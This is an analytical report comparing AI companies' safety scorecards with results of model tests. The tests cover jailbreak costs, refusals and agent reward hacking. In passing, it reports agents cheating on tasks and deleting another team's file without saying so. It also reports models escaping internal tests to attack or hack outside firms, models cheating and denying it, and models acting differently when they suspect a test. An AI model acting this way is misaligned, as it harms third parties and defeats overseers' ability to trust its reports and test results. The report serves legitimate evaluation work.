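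Someone would then have to grade Microsoft alongside the other four companies, using evidence from the same period. The Future of Life Institute could do this by adding Microsoft to its index. To be fair to Microsoft and OpenAI, its panel would have to separate Microsoft's tests of its own models from OpenAI's tests of the models Microsoft resells.

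## Safety tests of the companies' models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do better than Google DeepMind's on safety tests, and the Future of Life Institute's index also ranks both companies above Google DeepMind. But OpenAI's models do at least as well as Anthropic's on the tests, and there is little evidence about Meta's or Microsoft's models.

Testers examine a particular version of a model, accessed in a particular way and given a fixed set of tasks, while people who grade safety practices assess the company behind it. Test results and practice grades should be related, since a company that takes misuse seriously ought to sell models that are hard to misuse. But a company can release a well-guarded model one month and a poorly guarded one the next without changing its policies or its board.

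### The cost of defeating a model's safeguards

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 ranks four companies' flagship models by the cost of jailbreaking them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the full method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They prepared 360 harmful requests, split equally among five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They generated 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a stock of mostly public methods, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

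The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it passed FAR.AI's three-quarters mark in at least one field. They based the cost on an attacker using the random method.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attempts | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
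| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 attempts limits how common they can be, and so how cheaply an attacker could expect to find one, but it doesn't prove that none exist. The test therefore can't rank Anthropic against OpenAI.

The set-up doesn't seem to explain Google DeepMind's poor result. FAR.AI ran Gemini at its highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. It tested those two models about two weeks after Gemini, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested in the same week as Gemini, also resisted the attacks. The automated graders were also more likely to miss a successful attack than to count a failed one as a success. A check against human judgements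 found that they had missed about a quarter of the successful attacks on Gemini and counted about 5% of the failed ones as successes.

A skilled attacker may need to spend less than $278. Fewer than 2% of the random attempts on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's.

Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This is a fair objection, because FAR.AI deliberately chose realistic requests over extreme worst cases, so a company that saved its strongest defences for the worst requests could do badly on this test. But the requests still concerned weapons and cyberattacks, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, other developers already use defences against every type of weakness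 FAR.AI found. Gemini's failure is therefore some evidence about Google DeepMind's practice as well as about one model.

FAR.AI found a similar pattern in February, when it tested whether models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without a jailbreak. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

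The July result doesn't prove that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are secure. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which require more resources but can work better against strong defences. They also tested the models only in conversation, not as agents that use tools to carry out tasks.

### Refusing the right requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect result from FAR.AI. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tries to avoid this problem in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company's paper on the index, the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Both sets of requests cover the same types of harm. A model that refused every question about viruses, for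 instance, would stop a would-be attacker but lose marks for also refusing a biology student.

Four of the index's five evaluations are based on the public evaluations FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when someone uses common techniques to get around its safeguards.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, so their scores can reflect filters around the model as well as its training. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without such filters. This seems fair, because a motivated attacker could also run them unfiltered, but it means a company may lose points by releasing a model's weights. That matters most for Meta, given its history of open releases.

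The first edition of the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse. Its score therefore combines extreme risks with other serious harms, such as self-harm. It omits manipulation and bias, where the right response is more a matter of judgement, and leaves harmful use of tools for later. Loss of control is not one of the five broad areas in the accompanying risk taxonomy.

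Microsoft, which sells AI models, helped develop that taxonomy with the chipmaker NVIDIA and other partners. This gives Microsoft a say in which risks the index may cover next, but it doesn't mean the company influenced any scores.

Artificial Analysis scores individual models and posts the results on a live leaderboard, which included 56 models at launch. A company can therefore appear in several places, and its position can change whenever it or a rival releases a new model.

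### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day. The tracker covers agents as well as chatbots, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Press coverage focused on its test of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get credit for a task without doing it properly.

The test has 25 scenarios. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results:

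| Model | Company | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But differences within a company can be larger than differences between companies. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated less often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain.

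Cheating on an office task could lead to worse behavior, though it is not an extreme risk in itself. Anthropic's researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Gray Swan also measures how often an attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. A single attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind was therefore still behind OpenAI on preventing misuse in November, four months after FAR.AI's test, although Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's results are not directly comparable.

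These rates understate the danger from a persistent attacker, because the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. Arena, the company whose rankings the Future of Life Institute used to select developers, measured a similar effect in a separate test of 15 open-weight models working as agents. On average, the models complied with a dangerous request about 15% of the time, but at least one of five tries succeeded 28.8% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Agents sometimes refused only after they had started using their tools. The test hasn't yet covered GPT, Claude or Gemini, so it can't be used to rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

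Google DeepMind did much better on another of Gray Swan's benchmarks. Its newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A business that lets an agent read its email might reasonably care more about prompt injection than about reward hacking.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. One of its co-founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't show that the results are biased, but OpenAI's first place would be more convincing if a group without them ran the test and got the same result.

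### Tests beside practice scores

The table compares the companies' rankings on the two tests with their rankings on the two scorecards of overall practice. For Gray Swan, the ranking uses each company's best result for reward hacking.

| Company | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | FAR.AI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Joint 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | Joint 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
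| Meta | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | 5 | – | – |

The two tests place Google DeepMind third, as does the Future of Life Institute, while AI Lab Watch ranks it above OpenAI. These results don't really conflict, because AI Lab Watch's scores come from 2025 and depend heavily on research and preparation for future systems, which neither test measures. The institute's index is not fully independent of this kind of evidence, since its current harms domain includes model benchmarks.

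The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with only three companies to compare, Google DeepMind would come last a third of the time by chance. But its models did badly in several misuse tests run by two different groups, which strengthens the case against it.

Anthropic leads on the practice scorecards, but in these tests it ties with OpenAI on FAR.AI's leaderboard and comes second for reward hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported earlier that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on its risk index, making it the safest frontier model at the time. Anthropic and its rivals have since released several newer models.

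The main gap in this evidence is Meta and Microsoft. FAR.AI didn't test either company's models, and Faisal's account of the reward-hacking results mentions none from either, so these tests can't confirm or contradict the practice scorecards, which place both companies well behind the other three. Testing OpenAI's models wouldn't be enough to judge Microsoft, because Microsoft now builds its own models and may add different safeguards to those it resells.

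### Dangers that refusals don't prevent

Most of these tests measure whether a model will help someone do harm. A model that refuses every harmful request can still cause harm while carrying out an ordinary task.

Anthropic and OpenAI did best at blocking misuse but still had trouble controlling their own models. In July 2026, the month FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's models, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. A UK evaluation then found that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed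 signs of deception during safety tests*).

Gray Swan's reward-hacking test comes closer to this danger, but its low rates apply only to its own scenarios. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. That was in July, before the release of the models at the top of Gray Swan's list. The newer models may have improved, or models may cheat more on hacking tasks than on office work.

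According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI says its newer models more often detect safety tests and adapt their answers. The UK's AI Security Institute has separately warned policymakers that methods for monitoring models are advancing too slowly to keep up with the models.

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its score will make it look safer than it is. Suspicion alone doesn't make a result wrong, since the model might behave the same way anyway. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as artificial.

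Models' suspicion that they are being tested is probably a bigger problem for tests of cheating than for tests of jailbreaks. A jailbreak looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and a separate filter can block it whether or not the model suspects a test. But an agent that behaves well only when it expects someone to check could do well on a cheating test and still cheat in real use. This could also distort company rankings, because a developer whose models were better at spotting tests might rank higher without being safer.

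## What a gap between two companies' scores means

Five scorecards rank the companies on what they do, write or promise, and Anthropic comes first on four of them. The ranks below leave out other companies, so Meta is third in SaferAI's ratings even though G42 scored higher.

| Scorecard | Date of evidence or scores | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
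| UK rapid review | October 2023 | 1 | 4 | Joint 2 | 5 | Joint 2 |
| White House commitments | December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Autumn 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |

Five companies make ten pairs. Some pairs keep the same order on every scorecard, and others don't:

| Pair | First company ahead | Second company ahead | Tied |
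|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic and Meta | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Meta | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind and Microsoft | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta and Microsoft | 2 | 2 | 0 |

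Anthropic always beats Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI always beats Meta. Five of the ten pairs change order at least once.

Some of these reversals are tiny. Meta leads Google DeepMind only in SaferAI's ratings, by one percentage point, and trails by 10 to 27 points on the three older scorecards. OpenAI outscores Anthropic only once, because of a single White House indicator.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to rank against each other. Google DeepMind led by one point in the UK review and by four on AI Lab Watch, while OpenAI led by two indicators in the White House study and by 0.27 on the index. The only wide gap is in SaferAI's ratings, where OpenAI leads by 13 points. OpenAI therefore has the stronger written policy, at least in its 2025 version, but the two scorecards of overall practice put different companies ahead.

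### Three recalculations

A company's lead means more if it remains after a reasonable change in what the scorecard counts. The three calculations below are original to this report. Each leaves out part of a scorecard and keeps the published figures for the rest.

The Future of Life Institute's index counts privacy, lobbying and military contracts as well as extreme risk. These are the results if only the three domains closest to extreme risk count, using the point value of each letter grade:

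| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Average of the three | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.97 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to about 0.13. The letter grades for all six domains give Anthropic a lead of 0.45, so using letters instead of exact scores doesn't explain the change. Most of Anthropic's advantage comes from current harms, governance and information sharing.

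OpenAI could even be slightly ahead of Anthropic on extreme risk. Each letter grade covers a band of scores, and OpenAI leads in risk assessment, though both companies have a C+ there. Depending on where the exact scores fall within their bands, the three-domain result could be anything from a 0.13 lead for OpenAI to a 0.37 lead for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is more certain. It grows from 0.69 to 0.77, and Google DeepMind would stay ahead even if all its scores were at the bottom of their bands and all of Meta's were at the top.

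In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on governance. Without that dimension, the remaining three count for a third each:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Average without governance | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 33% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 29% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 23% | 20% |
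| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 16% | 18% |

If governance is left out of the score, OpenAI passes Anthropic, and Google DeepMind and Meta tie. Someone who thinks that committees and job titles rarely stop a determined chief executive might prefer this scoring. The case for keeping governance seems stronger to most risk managers, because a threshold is of little use if nobody has the authority to enforce it. Leaving out risk identification instead would widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from one point to about three.

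The last calculation removes safety research from AI Lab Watch. The other six categories carry 86% of the weight, so dividing each company's remaining points by 0.86 gives its new score. Meta keeps 0.27 points for risk assessment and 0.42 for scheming, a total of 0.69, which becomes 0.8%. Microsoft has the same points plus 0.06 for planning, which brings its score to 0.9%.

| Company | Published score | Score without safety research |
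|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 0.9% |
| Meta | 5% | 0.8% |

Without the research scores, Meta's lead over Microsoft disappears, so Meta's higher rank came entirely from research. Microsoft then scores 0.1 points higher, but that difference is too small to rank it above Meta. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI also falls, from about 3.6 points to 1.1.

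Readers could reasonably leave research out, because a company can publish excellent papers without applying them to its own products, and large companies can afford to publish more. But published research may make other developers' models safer, which no internal safeguard does. It therefore makes sense to count research when judging how much a company contributes to the field, and it is reasonable to exclude it when judging only how the company handles its own models.

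Anthropic stays ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft in all of these calculations that include them. Its lead over OpenAI is less secure, except on AI Lab Watch.

### How much one grader can matter

The index's overall score is the average of six domain scores, and each domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades. Not every reviewer graded every domain. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from a C to a B, the domain score would rise by a quarter of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.04.

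About nine such changes would close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, and six or seven would close the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The effect of each change also depends on how many reviewers grade the domain. A one-letter change would move the score by about 0.08 with two reviewers and about 0.02 with all seven.

A reviewer who is equally harsh on every company doesn't affect the gaps between their scores, but one who consistently favored one company over another would. If one of four reviewers graded all six domains, and each time graded Anthropic one letter too high and OpenAI one letter too low, the gap between the two companies would grow by 0.5, which is more than the whole published lead. This is an extreme case, but outsiders can't rule it out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

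The White House study has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues report that its two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 marks, an average of about seven of the 30 marks per company. OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, so a few different decisions could have changed the order of these top four companies. The researchers published their reasons, so readers can check the marks.

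### Why a score isn't a probability of catastrophe

SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic means that Anthropic's policy earned about a third of the available marks. It isn't an estimate of how likely the company is to prevent or cause a disaster.

Gaps between safety scores are hard to interpret because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the scores against, as rain forecasts can be checked against the weather. Anthropic's score on the index is about twice Meta's, but this doesn't mean Anthropic is twice as safe. Stelling and colleagues suggest that adopting the industry's best written practices could make companies substantially safer, but only on the assumption that better frameworks reduce risk.

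Averages also let strengths make up for weaknesses. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing raises its overall score, even though publishing a system prompt would not help stop a model that had escaped its developer's control. A single serious failure, such as a stolen model or a missed test, might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and an average can hide it.

Companies also earn marks for openness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies "themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". Taking part in industry bodies helped too. The six highest scorers in their study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help with voluntary commitments, and membership was the main way to earn the mark for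 sharing information about risks. Some of the difference therefore comes from having joined, though members may well also be more careful than non-members. All five companies in this report were members, so membership doesn't affect the gaps between them.

Most importantly, the scorecards mainly grade precautions, while risk also depends on what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

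A company with better precautions can still pose more risk if its model is much more capable. Suppose its safeguards fail on one dangerous request in a thousand, and a weaker competitor's fail on one in a hundred. If each failure of the stronger model does a hundred times as much damage, that model will do ten times as much harm for the same number of dangerous requests. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so readers can't tell from a scorecard which of the two companies is more dangerous.

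eWeek advises business customers not to treat the index as a certificate of how safely a model will perform, and to ask the developer for current test results and incident-response plans.

### Coming first and still causing a catastrophe

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, one commenter hoped that readers would treat it only as a measure of relative responsibility. The site compared companies that were all trying to build AI that matches human abilities, so it couldn't show whether building such AI was responsible in the first place. The commenter wrote that a company could come first and still pose an unacceptable risk or cause a catastrophe.

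The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on an absolute scale. None scored above a C+, and the institute concludes from this that even the strongest companies are far from adequate. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Stuart Russell says on the institute's website that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

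All five companies' safety frameworks also consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, according to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The brief describes measuring added risk as often appropriate, because it shows what difference a release makes. But the total risk can grow if each company compares its model with a rival's dangerous one.

Like the gap between two scores, a ranking may not reflect a decline shared by every company. If all five companies cut their safety testing in half, their order might not change. Only an absolute grade would fall, and assigning one requires someone to decide what counts as adequate.

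People who accept the same evidence can disagree about how much a gap between two companies' scores matters. Those who think nobody should build superintelligence yet will care little that Anthropic has a C+ and OpenAI a C. Those who expect some company to build it anyway have more reason to care which is ahead, because a modest difference in precautions could matter a great deal. The scorecards can help the second group choose between companies, but they can't settle its disagreement with the first.

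### Do the graders favour Anthropic?

Many of the people who grade AI companies belong to a small community of researchers worried about extreme risk, and some critics suspect that this community likes Anthropic for social reasons. One commenter on the launch of AI Lab Watch, who had discussed the project with Stein-Perlman, thought the accusation had some merit. The commenter said that people in the community often preferred Anthropic to OpenAI but, when asked, showed only a shallow understanding of how the companies differed. The commenter welcomed the site partly because it would give these people specific differences to point to.

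Dan Hendrycks raised the related concern that the criteria gave so many points for work on scalable oversight that they rewarded the preferences of effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that is well represented in AI safety. He thought research shouldn't have to come from that movement to count as alignment research.

The personal links are real but mostly weak evidence. Stein-Perlman helped score the UK review before he built his own scorecard, and Anthropic came first in both. Two members of the index's panel have worked for organisations that study or test the companies. Robert Trager is at GovAI, and David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute. Such careers are normal in a small field, and the Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

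Some suspicions have been wrong. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader said they had thought Stein-Perlman and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, were the same person. Hatfield-Dodds was a separate commenter who questioned why the site displayed so many numbers, although those numbers ranked Anthropic first.

The graders have also criticised Anthropic severely. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the company's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", although the institute extends this criticism to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in its key findings. Anthropic was also the only company whose military work the panel explicitly weighed. These criticisms make crude favouritism less likely, but they don't rule it out, since a reviewer could write a harsh comment and still give a generous grade.

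Scorecards whose criteria the safety community didn't write are better evidence. Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford took their indicators word for word from the White House commitments. Anthropic came second, and would have come first without the commitment on society's greatest challenges. The UK government wrote the 42 practices in the 2023 review, where Anthropic led by seven points, although researchers from the safety community did some of the scoring. Anyone can also easily verify some of Anthropic's advantages. For instance, it is the only one of the four companies on the index that publishes its system prompts.

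The topics a scorecard covers can still favour one kind of company, even if every grader is honest. In a narrower exercise, testers examined how sixteen companies and labs handled reports of security flaws, partly by sending them test reports. Google scored 20 out of 20, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 18 each, Meta 14, Anthropic 13 and OpenAI 12. Large technology companies have had decades to set up such processes. A scorecard that mostly covered routine practices like this might put Microsoft near the top and Anthropic near the bottom.

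Handling bug reports well is useful, but it reveals less about extreme risk than testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. It is therefore reasonable for the scorecards to emphasise the areas where Anthropic is strong. Favouritism could plausibly explain a small lead, such as Anthropic's one point over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings. It is a poor explanation for Anthropic's lead over Meta, which appears on all five scorecards and is usually large.

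### What a large gap can support

On the index, Google DeepMind is the lowest of the top three but still leads Meta by 0.69 points. With four reviewers in each of the six domains, Google DeepMind would have 24 individual grades, and about 17 of them would have to fall by a full letter to close the gap. One or two biased reviewers couldn't cause that through ordinary differences of opinion.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than Meta in all six of the index's domains, so Meta would rank below them however the domains were weighted. On AI Lab Watch, Meta ties with OpenAI in three of the seven categories but beats none of the three companies in any category. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the index does depend on the weights, because a reader who cared only about risk assessment would rank OpenAI higher.

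The gap between the top three and Meta is good evidence that, by June 2026, Meta had shown less testing, planning and research on extreme risk. Meta answered the institute's survey, so secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the gap. A regulator with time to inspect only one of the four companies would have good reason to pick Meta, and a researcher choosing an employer could reasonably expect to find more safety work at the other three.

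The gap is weaker evidence about Meta's written policy, which SaferAI scored one point above Google DeepMind's and the index's panel placed only one grade below. The gap also can't show that Meta is the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. To judge that, the regulator would need to know what each company's strongest model can do, who has access to it and how well its safeguards work, including for models used only inside the company.

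## How stable the ranking is as companies and methods change

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, and Meta has scored lowest of the four companies each time. The order has changed once, in July 2025, when OpenAI passed Google DeepMind. These are the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the three editions since:

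| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 1.55 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |
| July 2025 | 2.64 (C+) | 2.10 (C) | 1.76 (C-) | 1.06 (D) |
| December 2025 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.08 (C) | 1.10 (D) |
| July 2026 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

The gaps between the companies' scores have changed more than their order. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.81 in the first edition and by 0.38 in the latest. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta has varied between 0.69 and 0.98 without a clear trend.

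Letter grades make some changes look bigger than they are. In July 2026, OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that took it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+, so its grade dropped to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, and it kept its C. One reviewer changing one grade by a letter could cause a drop as small as OpenAI's, so its lower grade is hardly evidence that the company got worse.

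Meta rose from sixth place among all the graded companies in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026, mostly because two rivals' scores fell. In December, fourth-placed xAI scored only 0.07 higher than Meta, with Z.ai between them. xAI and Z.ai then both fell below 0.9, so Meta would have come fourth in July even with its old score.

### Changes in the grading

The institute has changed its indicators, its panel and its list of companies in every edition:

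| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 |

Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served on all four panels. The rest of the membership has changed. Yoshua Bengio, for example, served only on the first.

New companies can change a company's rank but not its score, because the scale is absolute. The selection rule can also remove a company. Meta had no model at the frontier in December 2025, but the Future of Life Institute kept it for one more edition because Meta was still investing heavily in research.

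Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made their largest gains between the first and second editions, when the institute also made its largest cut to the indicators. Some of the gains may therefore come from the new method, though it didn't help every company. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, fell from 1.11 to 0.62.

In the first edition, companies that didn't engage with the institute's survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain, and OpenAI declined to take part. Even if a step means a full letter, the penalty lowered OpenAI's overall score by at most 0.17, less than the 0.23 by which it trailed Google DeepMind.

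OpenAI needed other gains to pass Google DeepMind in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reasons for ranking OpenAI second included a stronger safety framework, tests of models without their safeguards and more detail on outside testing. OpenAI had also answered the survey in full and was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI has stayed ahead of Google DeepMind since, by 0.23 to 0.34 points.

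Grades for current harms have been especially unstable. OpenAI's went from D+ to B, then to C- and C. After OpenAI received the B, the institute replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attacks with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. Reviewers also urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users. The published grades don't show how much each factor contributed to the fall from B to C-, but a fall of that size in one domain lowers the overall score by at least 0.2.

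Military use was an indicator in the index in 2024, disappeared in 2025 and returned in 2026. Lobbying moved from the transparency domain to governance and back. Such a move changes a company's grades in both domains even if its lobbying stays the same.

Safety frameworks allow a cleaner test of the effect of grading changes, because some companies kept the same document while the grading changed. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and panels have given it a C, then a C+ twice. Anthropic had the same policy in July and December 2025, and its grade also rose from a C to a C+.

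The likely cause is a change in who did the scoring. In July 2025 the institute used SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. In December it kept SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do all the scoring. OpenAI's score for this domain rose by at least 0.25, which added at least 0.04 to its overall score, even though its framework had not changed. That is more than the 0.03 difference that later lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+.

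Google DeepMind's framework grade rose further over the same months, from a D+ to a C+. The company had published a new version of the framework in September 2025, and a reviewer praised it for adding coverage of harmful manipulation and misalignment. The revision probably explains part of the rise, but SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% both before and after it.

### SaferAI's earlier ratings

SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, ranked Google DeepMind second. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025, as it did on the index. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), the July edition used 65 criteria. The autumn study by Stelling and colleagues used the same number.

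| SaferAI edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 22% | 20% | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google had done some good safety research but scored comparatively badly because its policies contain few solid commitments.

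Anthropic's score fell by a point between July and autumn 2025, although its policy had not changed. Re-marking the same policy can therefore move a score by a point, which is as large as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the autumn ratings.

The frameworks have changed faster than the ratings. At the end of 2025, METR listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and version 2 of OpenAI's. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had all published new versions, so only OpenAI's autumn score was still based on the framework in force.

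### Three decisions by OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if other developers' models already create a similar danger. OpenAI must disclose the adjustment publicly, and it must be able to argue that the change doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm and that its safeguards still protect better than its competitors' do. The reasoning, which also underlies Microsoft's similar comparison with existing tools, is that one company holding back alone may prevent little harm.

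The revision seemed at first to help OpenAI's score. Its framework grade rose from a D- in December 2024 to a C in July 2025, although Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's rose too. A reviewer criticised the competitor clause in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI adopted it, but the company still got a C+. The clause is one part of a long document, and reviewers ranked OpenAI above every company except Anthropic on the rest.

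In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 before publishing safety information about it, describing the early release as experimental. SaferAI's ratings couldn't directly reflect the delay because they cover only written frameworks.

The index may have reflected it briefly. Google DeepMind's score for risk assessment fell from 2.10 in December 2024 to 1.8 in July 2025, while OpenAI's rose from 2.10 to 2.2. A fall of 0.3 in one domain lowers the overall score by 0.05. By December 2025, a panel assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro had given Google DeepMind 2.68 for risk assessment.

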